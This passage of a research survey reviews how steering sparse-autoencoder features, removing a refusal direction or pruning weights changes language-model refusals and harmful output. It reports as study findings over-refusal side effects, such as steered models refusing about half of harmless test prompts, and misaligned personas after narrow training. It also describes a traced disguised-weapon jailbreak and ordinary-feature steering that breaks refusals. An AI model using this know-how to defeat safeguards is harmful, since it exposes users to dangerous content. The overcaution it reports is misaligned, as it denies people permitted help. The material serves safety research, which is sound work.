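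Steering the "refuse and redirect" feature down restored accuracy to 93%. Steering the harm-detection feature down on the correct option did not reliably work, but steering it up on the wrong option restored accuracy to 81%. So steering one feature was enough to undo the failure despite a real interaction, but the choice of feature mattered.

Anthropic presents this as preliminary work, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting. It is also not a case of claim (b), because both features have safety-relevant labels and a safety team would probably have examined them early.

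### Normalisation

Before a layer reads an activation, most transformers rescale it to a standard size. In the simplest version,

$$\hat{h} = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

where $\|h\|$ is the length of the activation. Every feature contributes to the length, so when one grows, the layer receives a weaker signal from all the others.

Suppose an activation has length 100 and steering adds a vector of length 100 at right angles to every feature already present. The new length is $\sqrt{100^2 + 100^2} \approx 141$, so after normalisation every existing feature reaches the next layer about 29% weaker. Adding a vector of length 300 weakens them by 68%. A feature that was just above a threshold can therefore drop below it, even though its direction doesn't overlap with the steered one. A vector of length 10 would weaken the others by only 0.5%, so normalisation should matter much more for strong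 steering than for ordinary variation in a single feature.

### Overlap between directions

Superposition adds another way for steering to disturb unrelated features. Let $d_i$ and $d_j$ be feature directions of length one, and let the reading of feature $j$ be $h \cdot d_j$, the amount of the activation that lies along its direction. Steering along $d_i$ with strength $\alpha$ changes this reading to

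$$(h + \alpha d_i)\cdot d_j = h \cdot d_j + \alpha \cos\theta_{ij}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two directions. The reading shifts by $\alpha$ times the cosine, whatever the text.

The typical cosine between random directions depends only on the number of dimensions, $d$. If we rotate the space so that $d_i$ lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of $d_j$. The squares of the $d$ entries of $d_j$ sum to one, so each square averages $1/d$ and a typical entry has size $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64. With $\alpha = 100$, an unrelated reading typically shifts by about 1.6, up or down.

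A shift of 1.6 is negligible for a feature whose usual strength is 50, but it may matter for a feature with a threshold of 1. Some readings will also move much further than this typical amount. Among 34 million random directions, as many as in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, the biggest rise would be between 8 and 9. Trained directions are not random, and features with related meanings often overlap far more than random directions do, so the calculation is probably closer to a minimum for those features.

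The shifts from two steered features add, so overlap alone does not make the features interact. Steering 25 unrelated features by 100 each typically gives a total shift of about 7.8, because random shifts partly cancel and their total grows with the square root of their number. The features interact only if that total crosses a threshold.

An attacker can also exploit overlap between features by changing the input. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested this in their toy models with small, deliberately harmful changes, at most 10% of the average input's size. Vulnerability to these changes more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features stored per dimension.

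The pentagon described earlier, with five features in two dimensions, shows why. Ignoring the threshold, the reading of the first feature is its own strength plus 0.31 times the strength of each neighbour and −0.81 times the strength of each of the other two. An attacker who changes only the first feature by an amount $\delta$ moves the reading by $\delta$. If the attacker spreads a change of the same total size over all five, in proportion to these weights, the reading moves by

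$$\delta\sqrt{1 + 2(0.31)^2 + 2(0.81)^2} \approx 1.58\,\delta$$

The squared error in that reading is then 2.5 times as large, which equals the number of features per dimension.

This resembles the worry about ordinary features, since small changes to unrelated features produce a large error in an important one. But the changes simply add together, at least until a threshold takes effect, so the result supports interference more than interaction. Elhage and colleagues also hesitated to say how far superposition explains such attacks in practice, because there are good explanations that don't involve it. Training the toy models to resist attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against attacks as large as 80% of the input's size.

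### A dangerous mixture, traced

Ordinary features can interact through these mechanisms. To see how they do so on a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph, a map of which features fed into which others. They replace the feed-forward layers with transcoder features and add error nodes to account for the remaining difference from the real model. The strength of each link is the source feature's activity times a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming links. They then prune the weak links, group similar features by hand, and test the resulting account by inhibiting features in the real model.

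Lindsey and colleagues used this method on a request to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce toxic chloramine gas when mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses this request but will write an advertisement for either product alone. If $g$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the model also doesn't refuse to write an advertisement for cleaning in general, then the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which is the whole effect.

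In the graph, features for bleach and ammonia feed features for the danger of mixing cleaning chemicals. Those feed features for harmful requests, which feed refusal. Two ordinary features therefore combine into something relevant to harm within a single forward pass. But the model also computed an intermediate feature that anyone would label dangerous, which supports the objection that recurring combinations acquire their own features.

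A similar pattern appears in the trace of a direct request for instructions to build a weapon. Features for the weapon and the word "make" together activate features for making the weapon, which lead to features for dangerous requests and then to refusal. Lindsey and colleagues also found that, across prompts, features for many specific kinds of harm feed into more general "harmful request" features. They suggest that the model learns about specific harms from its original training text, and that later safety training connects them to refusal.

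Studies of open models support this. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) found that two chat models have separate sets of features for harm and refusal, and that the harm features causally affect the refusal features. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, the feature that most influenced a model's response to a prompt about hugging was one for sexual content. That label is relevant to safety, but the feature seems to have been responding to something innocent.

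It is less clear which combinations get a feature. An ordinary SAE can represent "Starbucks" with its own feature or as the sum of a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature, but that sum would look the same for a text that merely mentions both. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) adds products of features to the SAE's sum, so the contribution of "star" can depend on whether "coffee" is active. The learned strength of these pair terms had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the features occur together, so frequency may be a poor guide to which combinations have a meaning of their own. In the same paper, 64 shared directions were enough to capture most of the interactions, which would make a search far more manageable than checking trillions of pairs separately.

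This is only indirect evidence about behaviour, because the pair terms describe how best to reconstruct an activation, and later layers may use the features differently. PolySAE also reconstructs activations only about as well as an ordinary SAE, so the products are not obviously needed for reconstruction. The models were also small, with at most about 2 billion parameters.

### When the danger feature does not form

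Lindsey and colleagues also traced a partly successful jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, that disguised the name of a weapon. Claude 3.5 Haiku pieced the name together in its output without first forming an internal feature for the whole word, so at that stage nothing could trigger a refusal. After the name appeared, features for the weapon and for a request for instructions were both active, but the feature for making the weapon was not. Two features related to harmful requests were active at only about 30% and 10% of their level when the request was made directly. The model began to comply and refused only when it reached a new sentence.

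The researchers suspected that the attention heads had failed to combine the two groups of features. To test this, they activated a feature for making the weapon as soon as the name appeared. "Harmful request" features then became active and the model could refuse at once. Features for the weapon in general were much less effective, raising the probability of an immediate refusal to 6% at most.

This is the closest the traces come to supporting claim (b). For a few tokens, the graph shows ordinary copying and grammar processes producing a harmful answer while the safety features are nearly inactive. But the failure occurred because a combination of features did not form. This inactivity was also brief, since features for making the weapon reached about 80% of their usual level once the model had written out what it was about to explain. A monitor on those features could have stopped the answer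 there, before most of the harmful detail.

Even the eventual refusal relied on ordinary features. Features for harmful requests combined with features for the start of a new sentence to produce the word "However". When the researchers set the new-sentence features to zero, the model mostly refused without the "However" if they held the attention patterns fixed, but went on complying if they let attention respond.

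Refusal can also occur without the specific danger feature. The April edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a differently disguised request that the model refused although no feature for making the weapon seemed to be involved. The researchers reasoned that the word "make" was unimportant, and found that the model also refused a harmless version about detecting the weapon. One feature for the weapon appeared to promote the harmful-request features, but it was even more active on a plainly worded harmless question that the model answered, so it could not explain the refusal by itself. Something else in the context must have mattered, but when the researchers traced further back they mostly found error nodes.

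### What the traces leave out

Ameisen and colleagues made attribution graphs linear, apart from feature thresholds, by fixing attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values for the prompt. A graph can therefore show that information moved from one token to another, but not which pair of features caused an attention head to move it, which is why the banana example needed a new method.

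That method is also incomplete, because it explains a head's attention scores, but the attention weights depend on competition among all the tokens. It can't yet identify the important suppressive effects automatically, and it studies one prompt at a time. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced an interactive tool for investigating what attention heads do, modelled on earlier tools that show a feature's activity across many texts.

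The transcoder is also only a partial copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layers of a small 18-layer model with the largest transcoder they had trained for it. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy prompts and those the original got wrong. The error nodes fill the gap for any particular prompt, but nobody can interpret them. In the graph for a garbled request to write malicious software, they accounted for almost everything on the garbled words. A graph also shows only active features unless researchers add others by hand, so it can easily miss a safety feature that should have become active but didn't.

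Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are a biased selection of successes. The chemical example therefore shows that a model can compute a feature for a dangerous combination, but not how often models do so. The unexplained prompts might involve the same kind of mechanism, or combinations without a clear feature might be most common among them.

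Pruning makes it hard to rule out that interactions among ordinary features cause failures. It typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes in a graph and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. A failure with two or three strong causes would probably still be visible in the pruned graph, but one caused by hundreds of weak influences could disappear along with the pruned links. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose using tools from physics to develop methods that guarantee a limit on how much the discarded detail can matter. This is a research agenda, and no such guarantee yet covers the graphs described here.

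## Experiments that steer safety-relevant features

An attribution graph explains what a model did on one prompt. With steering, researchers can test whether changing a feature makes the model safer on many prompts. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that removing one direction stopped most refusals in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified refusal features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on general benchmarks, even on inputs unrelated to refusal. In *Evaluating Feature Steering*, an Anthropic case study on social bias, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues (2024) steered 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Moderate steering could shift the model's biases without much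 loss of capability, but some features also shifted biases that their labels did not mention.

The refusal direction is impressive evidence that steering can control a safeguard. But preventing harmful answers is harder than breaking that safeguard, because a developer has to cover every route to a harmful answer, while an attacker needs only one change that works.

### Turning refusal up

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* gives a simple comparison between a chosen feature and a random one. To find a refusal feature, the researchers ran an example of a refused hacking request through the SAE and looked for features that fired often and strongly on the words of the refusal. They then added the chosen feature's decoder direction at one layer, for every token except the first. These are the refusal rates for the larger of their two models, which has 4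 billion parameters:

| Prompts | Unsafe, unsteered | Unsafe, steered | Safe, unsteered | Safe, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 68.5% | 95.0% | 3.2% | 51.6% |
| WildGuard | 40.5% | 54.9% | 4.4% | 30.7% |
| Mixed set | 76.0% | 93.0% | 0.8% | 28.5% |

Steering made the model refuse more often, but on all three sets, refusals of safe prompts rose by more percentage points than refusals of unsafe ones. The researchers wanted the model to refuse everything, so by their standard this was a success. A developer, however, would have a model that refuses half of the harmless questions in XSTest, a set that includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Steering was more selective in the smaller model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Its refusals on XSTest rose from 59.5% to 76% for unsafe prompts and from 4.4% to 9.6% for safe ones.

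In the random-feature steering result mentioned earlier, the larger model's refusal rate on unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 68.5% to 2.3%. This drop is hard to interpret because the researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", so gibberish without such a phrase would look like compliance.

Choosing features more carefully may help. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* starts from how often each feature fires. Suppose a feature fires with probability $p$ on tokens from harmful responses and $q$ on tokens from harmless ones. The difference between the two is

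$$j = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. This is zero if the feature fires equally often on both and largest if it always fires on one and never on the other. Adding up $j$ over all features gives a distance between two sets of responses. The method then looks for features that, when steered, most quickly move the model's firing pattern away from the harmful examples and towards the harmless ones.

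Steering one feature changes how often many others fire, because their directions overlap. A feature can therefore rank highly even if it fires about equally often on harmful and harmless responses, which may be why six of the ten most influential features had no obvious connection to safety. Another language model rated responses to jailbreak prompts, and steering with ten features chosen this way got the best overall safety scores of the steering methods compared. Its harmlessness score was 4.86 out of 5, but the lowest in the comparison was 4.47, so no method could score much higher than the others.

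The same work also tested how long the effect of steering lasts by adding a steering vector at layer 16 for a single token in a different task. The effect was visible in later layers at that token but had mostly gone by the next one. Steering usually has to continue throughout an answer, unless the first few words determine the rest.

### Suppressing harm and adding refusal

A refusal feature may be too weak if the model is already strongly inclined towards a harmful answer. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, therefore suppressed features that support the harmful answer and strengthened refusal at the same time. Their method has three steps:

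1. Run the unsteered model and keep the opening of its answer, up to 32 tokens.
2. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to the main words that this opening shares with the prompt, by multiplying the feature's activity by the gradient. Select the 12 features that contributed most, from layer 14 onwards.
3. Generate the answer again with those 12 features held at zero, and add two refusal features for the first eight tokens.

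The method selects the 12 harmful features afresh for each prompt, but the two refusal features are always the same. Ding and colleagues chose these mainly by the score

$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{refusal}} - \max(\mu_{\text{neutral}},\, \mu_{\text{harmful}})$$

where each $\mu$ is the feature's average activity on one type of answer. A feature that fires on any polite reply scores close to zero, since it is just as active on neutral answers.

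For testing, the researchers wrote 900 harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks. In one, someone crowdfunding an independent film asks how to pass off a backer's suspicious money as many small donations. They held out a third of the requests for evaluation. The main model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, has no chat training and answered about 90% of the requests harmfully. That figure is high partly because the researchers had revised the prompts after seeing which ones worked on this model.

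| Method | Harmful | Refusal | Other safe answer | Broken output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Random features | 90.4% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| CorrSteer-A | 43.7% | 23.7% | 12.3% | 20.3% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% |

CorrSteer-A adds features whose activity correlates with refusal. It halved the harmful answers, but a fifth of its outputs were unusable. A study that reported only the fall in harmful answers would have counted those unusable outputs as successes. REINS did much better on both measures. Two other language models also judged its answers and gave similar results, with harmful rates of 25.3% and 20%.

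The two halves of REINS have different effects. When Ding and colleagues only suppressed the harmful features, the model tended to give harmless answers without refusing. When they only added the refusal features, it refused more often but still gave many harmful answers.

Ding and colleagues found that 23 of the 25 features REINS selected most often on this model were about harmful content. For the crowdfunding request, REINS suppressed features for obtaining drugs and looking up private addresses, although the request mentioned neither. So although the prompts looked innocent, the harmful answers still depended on features that a safety team would recognise as safety-relevant.

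This counts against claim (b), that ordinary features cause failures while the labelled ones stay inactive, but not conclusively. The method gives less weight to formatting features, so it would tend to miss some ordinary features that mattered. The audit covered only the features selected most often, so it could have missed combinations of ordinary features that vary from prompt to prompt. With REINS, about a quarter of the prompts still produced harmful answers, which may have depended on harmful features outside the top 12 or on no harmful features at all.

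Applying REINS to every prompt also lowered the model's accuracy, from 50.0% to 45.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and from 40.0% to 35.1% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The model changed its answer to 26.4% of these questions. Ding and colleagues nearly eliminated these effects by adding a gate, which applies the steering only if the prompt's features resemble those of known harmful prompts. With the gate, accuracy was 49.9% on MMLU-Pro and 40.0% on GPQA, and only 0.1% of answers changed.

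The gate may be more useful than the steering. It opened on 99.3% of the harmful test prompts and 3.5% of the others. If a developer returned a fixed refusal whenever it opened, at most 0.7% of the harmful prompts would get a harmful answer, compared with 26.7% for the gated steering. With steering, though, the model might still give useful answers to some of the harmless prompts that open the gate. The gate was trained on prompts written in the same way as the test prompts, so it could do worse on a new kind of disguise.

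### Personas

Unlike refusal, which is a response to one request, some failures affect a model's whole character. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions too. This change seems too diffuse for any single feature to explain.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared the SAE features of GPT-4o before and after this kind of training. Several features for misaligned characters had become more active, and one for a toxic persona had the strongest effect. Turning it up in the original model produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in a misaligned model reduced the misalignment.

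This is some of the best evidence for steering. The failure was broad and came from training rather than artificial steering, and one feature with a recognisable label controlled much of it. The researchers also suppressed a behaviour that the model was already showing, which is the use of steering that matters for safety. However, they knew which failure they were looking for and could compare the model with a version that didn't have it. Finding the right feature would be harder for a developer with only one model and no known failure.

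In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two open models. Their procedure takes a description of a trait, generates prompts that encourage or discourage it, and computes a difference-in-means direction. Subtracting this direction from a model that had picked up the trait in training reduced the trait but also lowered the model's general ability. Adding the direction during training did less damage to that ability. If steering already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it, and the developer can then remove the steering.

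### Pruning weights shared across harms

A different kind of evidence comes from changing a model's weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that a model needs to write harmful answers. For each weight $W$, they computed

$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

where the loss $L$ is low when the model is likely to write a given harmful answer. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answer less likely. They took the weights with the most negative scores, left out any that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero.

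Setting about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights to zero sharply reduced harmful answers. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. The reduction persisted when the researchers disabled the model's refusals and began the harmful answer for it. The model then often produced incoherent text instead of usable instructions. Removing random weights of similar size did not have this effect.

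The weights were also largely shared across types of harm. In one test, Orgad and colleagues selected weights using only malware examples, excluding any that overlapped with the harm they would test. Removing those weights also greatly reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The weights for two types of harm overlapped substantially, while those for harm and for trivia questions barely overlapped.

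This supports the idea that harmful behaviour is localised. If each kind of harmful answer came from its own combination of ordinary features, we would have little reason to expect weights found with malware to matter for hate speech. Instead, the many routes to a harmful answer seem to pass through a common bottleneck, and blocking it stops them all.

The study does not show that steering a feature would work equally well. A feature's strength varies with the input, while a weight is a fixed part of the computation and can affect many features at once. Tens of thousands of weights spread over many layers need not correspond to any single direction. Orgad and colleagues also say they have shown that these weights are necessary but not that they are sufficient, because a model with only these weights would not work. The combinations that decide whether an answer becomes harmful could still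 occur before the bottleneck. The examples were answers to openly harmful requests, so the same weights may not matter when an agent does harm through a series of innocent-looking steps.

The ability to write harmful text was separate from knowledge about harm. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous, and fine-tuning on harmful examples restored most of the harmful behaviour. Removing the weights for either refusal or harmful writing left the other intact. A developer who strengthens refusal therefore leaves the model able to write harmful text for anyone who bypasses the refusal.

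This separation appeared mainly in models with safety training. In a series of checkpoints from the open model OLMo 3, it became clear only once developers began training the model to prefer good answers over bad ones. It also got stronger with model size, which is encouraging for using this kind of intervention on larger models. However, the largest model in the main experiments had only 32 billion parameters.

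Pruning has side effects too. The pruned models followed instructions less well and refused too often, including on innocent questions about financial advice. Orgad and colleagues also found that pruning a small set of weights reduced emergent misalignment, often even when they had selected the weights using a different type of bad training data. But pruning the weights for harmful answers did not reduce it, so a fix for one kind of failure may not work for another, even if both would be labelled "harm".

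### Detecting a concept and controlling it

Most searches for safety-relevant features begin with the texts that activate them, which finds features that detect a concept, but developers need features that control the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured detection and control separately in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each feature, they listed the 20 words its direction most directly promotes. The feature's input score is the share of its most activating words that appear on this list. For its output score, they amplified the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measured how much more likely the model became to produce a word from the list.

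Very few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, features mostly detected words, and in the last third they mostly promoted them. One early feature responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was nearly zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing "primary school". A later feature never responded to the word "hair" but was good at making the model write about hair.

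Poor steering results can partly reflect poor feature selection. On a benchmark of 500 concepts, Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 at layer 20 of the larger model when they steered with features chosen in the usual way, and 0.546 after they discarded features with output scores below 0.1. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.075, nearly twice as high as steering with the remaining features.

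These were general concepts, and the output score suits some safety behaviours better than others. Refusals have typical words, such as "I cannot", so a feature that promotes those words is a good candidate for steering. Deception has no typical words, since a lie about a delivery date and a lie about a test result may have none in common. A feature that makes the model write "deceive" more often could be useless for making it honest.

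Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, encountered this problem with deception. They computed directions for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some by difference in means and others by logistic regression, which finds the boundary that best separates two classes. They scaled each direction so that a strength of 1 moved the average activation when the behaviour was absent exactly onto the average activation when it was present.

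For deception and high stakes, logistic regression gave the best detector on new kinds of data, but difference in means gave the better steering direction. For sycophancy, an attention-based version of logistic regression steered best. This may be because the sycophantic and honest replies in the data differed mostly in their last word, and the attention-based version could learn to focus on it. High stakes and sycophancy were easiest to detect at layers 20 and 19, respectively, but steering worked best at layers 6 to 10.

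Bajwa and Poesio asked the model whether a transcript showed the target behaviour and measured how far steering shifted its answer from "no" to "yes". They also had the steered model write its own replies, which another language model scored from 1 to 10. Adding the difference-in-means direction for deception made the model more likely to call a transcript deceptive, but on new data it changed the deception score of the model's own replies by at most 1.4 points. The direction seems to control whether the model labels text as deceptive more than whether it deceives. If suppression works the same way, turning the direction down could make a model worse at detecting deception without making it more honest.

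The experiments did produce one large change in behaviour. Steering with the difference-in-means direction for sycophancy at a strength of 1 raised the sycophancy score on new data from about 1 to 9.42. But the coherence score was only 4.17 out of 10, compared with 9.21 at half that strength. Each figure is the average of a judge's scores for only 24 replies, and nobody had checked those scores against human ratings, so the exact values don't mean much.

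Bajwa and Poesio started every test from text that did not show the target behaviour, so they tested whether steering can induce a behaviour. They say that suppression needs its own evaluation. A feature that induces a behaviour when turned up can easily fail to suppress it when turned down. If any one of five features is enough to make a model flatter its user, turning up one of them will produce flattery, but turning it down will leave four others that can still produce it. Many striking demonstrations, such as the scam email that Templeton and colleagues got from Claude 3 Sonnet, also induce a behaviour. They show that a feature can cause the behaviour, but a safety team also needs to know whether the behaviour can happen without that feature.

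### Overlap with language

Even a feature that controls the right behaviour may also encode something else. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) looked for overlap between safety features and features for the language of the conversation. They worked with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in eight languages. At each layer, they took the five features that best predicted harmful answers and the five that best identified the language. They found each harm feature's highest cosine similarity with any of the language features and averaged the five values.

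When they set the harm features to zero for Hindi prompts, harmful answers fell in all three models. The side effects followed the overlap:

| Model | Overlap | Fully fluent answers after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.518 | 76.1% |
| Qwen | 0.541 | 79.3% |
| Gemma | 0.041 | 95.4% |

Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their answers in Hindi, while Gemma mostly stayed in the right language. In a more drastic experiment, Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced harm features for Vietnamese with their Chinese counterparts and removed the Vietnamese features for harmless answers. In Qwen, where the two languages' safety features were very similar, the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points, but harmful answers fell by only 4 points.

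Choosing safety features at right angles to the language features kept the answers in Vietnamese, but harmful answers then fell by 12.4% in relative terms instead of 20.4%. Removing the language effect therefore also removed part of the safety effect, and the developer had to choose how much of each to accept. Some models have layers where steering works better. At layer 18 of Llama, where the overlap for German was only 0.093, strengthening features for harmless answers cut harmful ones by about 12 percentage points and left 92% of answers fully fluent.

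Overlap could produce these side effects without any interaction. That makes the damage easier to anticipate, because a developer can compute the overlap from the SAE's weights before steering. But only a handful of experiments suggest that overlap predicts damage, and the three models differ in many other ways.

Safety tests run only in English would probably miss this. English safety features tended to overlap least with those of other languages in the later layers, and a test in one language wouldn't reveal that the model had switched to the wrong language unless someone checked for it.

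### When several features do the same job

Experiments that remove one feature at a time can also miss safeguards that have a backup, just as they miss the two features in the earlier example that could each silence a neuron. If a harmful request activates three refusal features and any two are enough for a refusal, the model will still refuse when any one is removed. Each feature will therefore seem not to matter, even though the three together are the whole safeguard.

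Evidence suggests that refusal works somewhat like this. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched two open chat models for sets of SAE features whose removal turns a refusal into a harmful answer. They started with features close to the refusal direction and dropped the unnecessary ones. They then fitted a statistical model that includes products of pairs of features to find others that interact with the set. Some features that were inactive on the original prompt became active only after the researchers suppressed earlier ones.

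This kind of backup is easy to overlook because it is inactive when the model runs normally, so attribution graphs leave it out and setting it to zero changes nothing. To find it, researchers have to suppress the main features and then look again at what the model is doing.

Researchers also can't rule out backups by checking the angles between directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several directions that control refusal, and whole regions of such directions, where earlier work had found one. It also showed that two directions at right angles can still affect each other. Removing one at an early layer changes what later layers compute, so those layers may write more or less of the other.

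They therefore proposed a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. Some pairs of refusal directions came close to passing, which suggests that refusal has more than one mechanism. By contrast, the three features that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found were nearly at right angles but could replace one another.

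Removing a single refusal direction works well, which is consistent with many features controlling refusal, including backups. A direction found by difference in means contains everything that differs on average between harmful and harmless prompts, so unlike a single SAE feature, it can include parts of many refusal features. In the original experiments, the researchers also removed the direction at every layer and token position, which would catch any backup that later layers wrote along it.

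The number of features a developer needs also varies between models. Ding and colleagues considered up to eight refusal features on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and kept two, because the others did not improve the results. They kept all eight on the 2-billion-parameter version, which the results on the larger model gave no reason to expect.

Backup features make a safeguard more robust, because a jailbreak that suppresses one refusal feature may not stop the model from refusing. They also make harmful behaviour harder to remove, because the developer has to suppress every feature that can produce it. In both cases, if removing a feature has little effect, the feature may do nothing or other features may be compensating for its loss.

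This kind of redundancy is a large interaction, but it occurs among features with safety-relevant labels. It is a reason to steer sets of features rather than single ones, but it doesn't show that ordinary features combine to cause harm. It is also much easier to investigate, because there are few candidates. With 50 known refusal features, testing every pair takes 1,225 runs per prompt and testing every set of three takes 19,600, which is tedious but feasible for a small model.

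## Experiments that steer ordinary features

There are far too many ordinary features to test every combination, but researchers can steer them one at a time and check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Several teams have done this since 2025. All found that refusals sometimes fail, but they disagree about why.

### A thousand features and a hundred harmful requests

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested open models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten kinds of harm, including fraud, malware and disinformation. Without steering, none of the models complied with any request. The researchers then added a vector to the activations at one layer, for every token of the prompt and the answer except special formatting tokens. Some vectors pointed in random directions, and the others were the decoder directions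 of 1,000 features from an SAE that the company Goodfire trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B.

They set the steering strength to $c\,\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average length of an activation at that layer. For the main tests, they used $c = 0.75$ for Llama and $c = 0.5$ for the Qwen and Falcon models. At these strengths the models kept nearly all of their general ability, and Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than 1%.

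Another language model judged the answers and counted incoherent or repetitive ones as safe. The results therefore measure harmful answers, whereas the random-feature control described earlier measured lost refusals. People checked 100 of the answers that the judge had labeled harmful and disagreed with six of the labels.

Steering with random directions produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time in Llama and 3.8% in Qwen. Steering with SAE features also produced them 4.6% of the time in Llama. The rate varied widely by type of request. With random directions, Llama's rate was 13% for fraud and deception but 0.1% for sexual content and for economic harm.

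*The Rogue Scalpel* (ICLR 2026) reports in its abstract that steering in random directions produces harmful compliance 1–13% of the time, and that the potential harm from SAE features is "comparable". The 2025 preprint gave 2–27% for random directions and 2–4 percentage points more for SAE features. The new maximum of 13% matches Llama's rate for fraud, its worst category, so 4–5% is a better guide to the typical risk. In a smaller test with a single request, for bomb-making instructions, the rate of harmful compliance was still 1–4 percentage points higher for SAE features than for random directions.

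On this evidence, steering with a meaningful feature is about as risky as steering with a random direction. Of the 1,000 SAE features, 353 broke the model's refusal on at least five requests, compared with 387 of 1,000 random directions. This comparison slightly overstates the relative risk of random directions, because the researchers applied them at layer 16, where Llama was most vulnerable, and the SAE features at layer 19.

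The labels of the most effective features described ordinary concepts, such as brand identity, lists of options, and verbs like "might" that express possibility. Korznikov and colleagues also steered the brand-identity feature through Goodfire's public steering service, using its default settings. When asked for a scam email, the model responded that it would not really write one, then wrote one. It answered some other requests after describing them as fiction.

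### Why a list of dangerous features falls short

The damage was spread across many features. Of the 1,000 SAE features, 817 broke at least one request, and the worst broke only 35 of the 100. Developers therefore couldn't prevent most of the damage by listing a few features and avoiding steering them. Korznikov and colleagues also calculated how often features that had broken a request in one category broke requests in another. These rates were low, and often close to the rate for features in general. Knowing that a feature breaks a request for malware is therefore little help in predicting whether it will break a request for forged documents.

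A list of which features are safe to steer is useful only if testing a feature on a manageable number of requests shows how it will behave on the rest. If steering a feature makes the model comply with 1% of harmful requests, the feature still has a 37% chance of passing a test with 100 of them. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has 34 million features, so testing each one on 100 requests would mean judging 3.4 billion answers, and the results would hold for only one steering strength and one model.

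Some features are nonetheless more dangerous than others. The average feature broke 4.6 requests. If the failures were independent, at most about 10 features in 1,000 would have broken none, but 183 did. A feature that broke 35 would also have been almost impossible. Screening could therefore remove some of the worst features, but it could not show that the rest are safe.

The problem is more manageable for a developer who wants to steer only one or two features. Testing one feature on 10,000 harmful requests is feasible, and if steering it causes no failures, the true failure rate on similar requests is probably below 0.03%. The developer would have to repeat the test after changing the strength or adding another feature. Even then, the developer would learn little about other kinds of requests.

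### Vectors that make a model more useful

Developers are more likely to steer a model to make it useful than at random. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), Xiong, He and colleagues tested two such steering vectors on three open models. One was meant to reduce unnecessary refusals. To build it, they paired 100 harmless instructions with the opening of a refusal and of a helpful answer, and found the main direction that separated the two. The other was meant to make the model answer in JSON, a standard data format. They built it by comparing prompts with and without a request for JSON.

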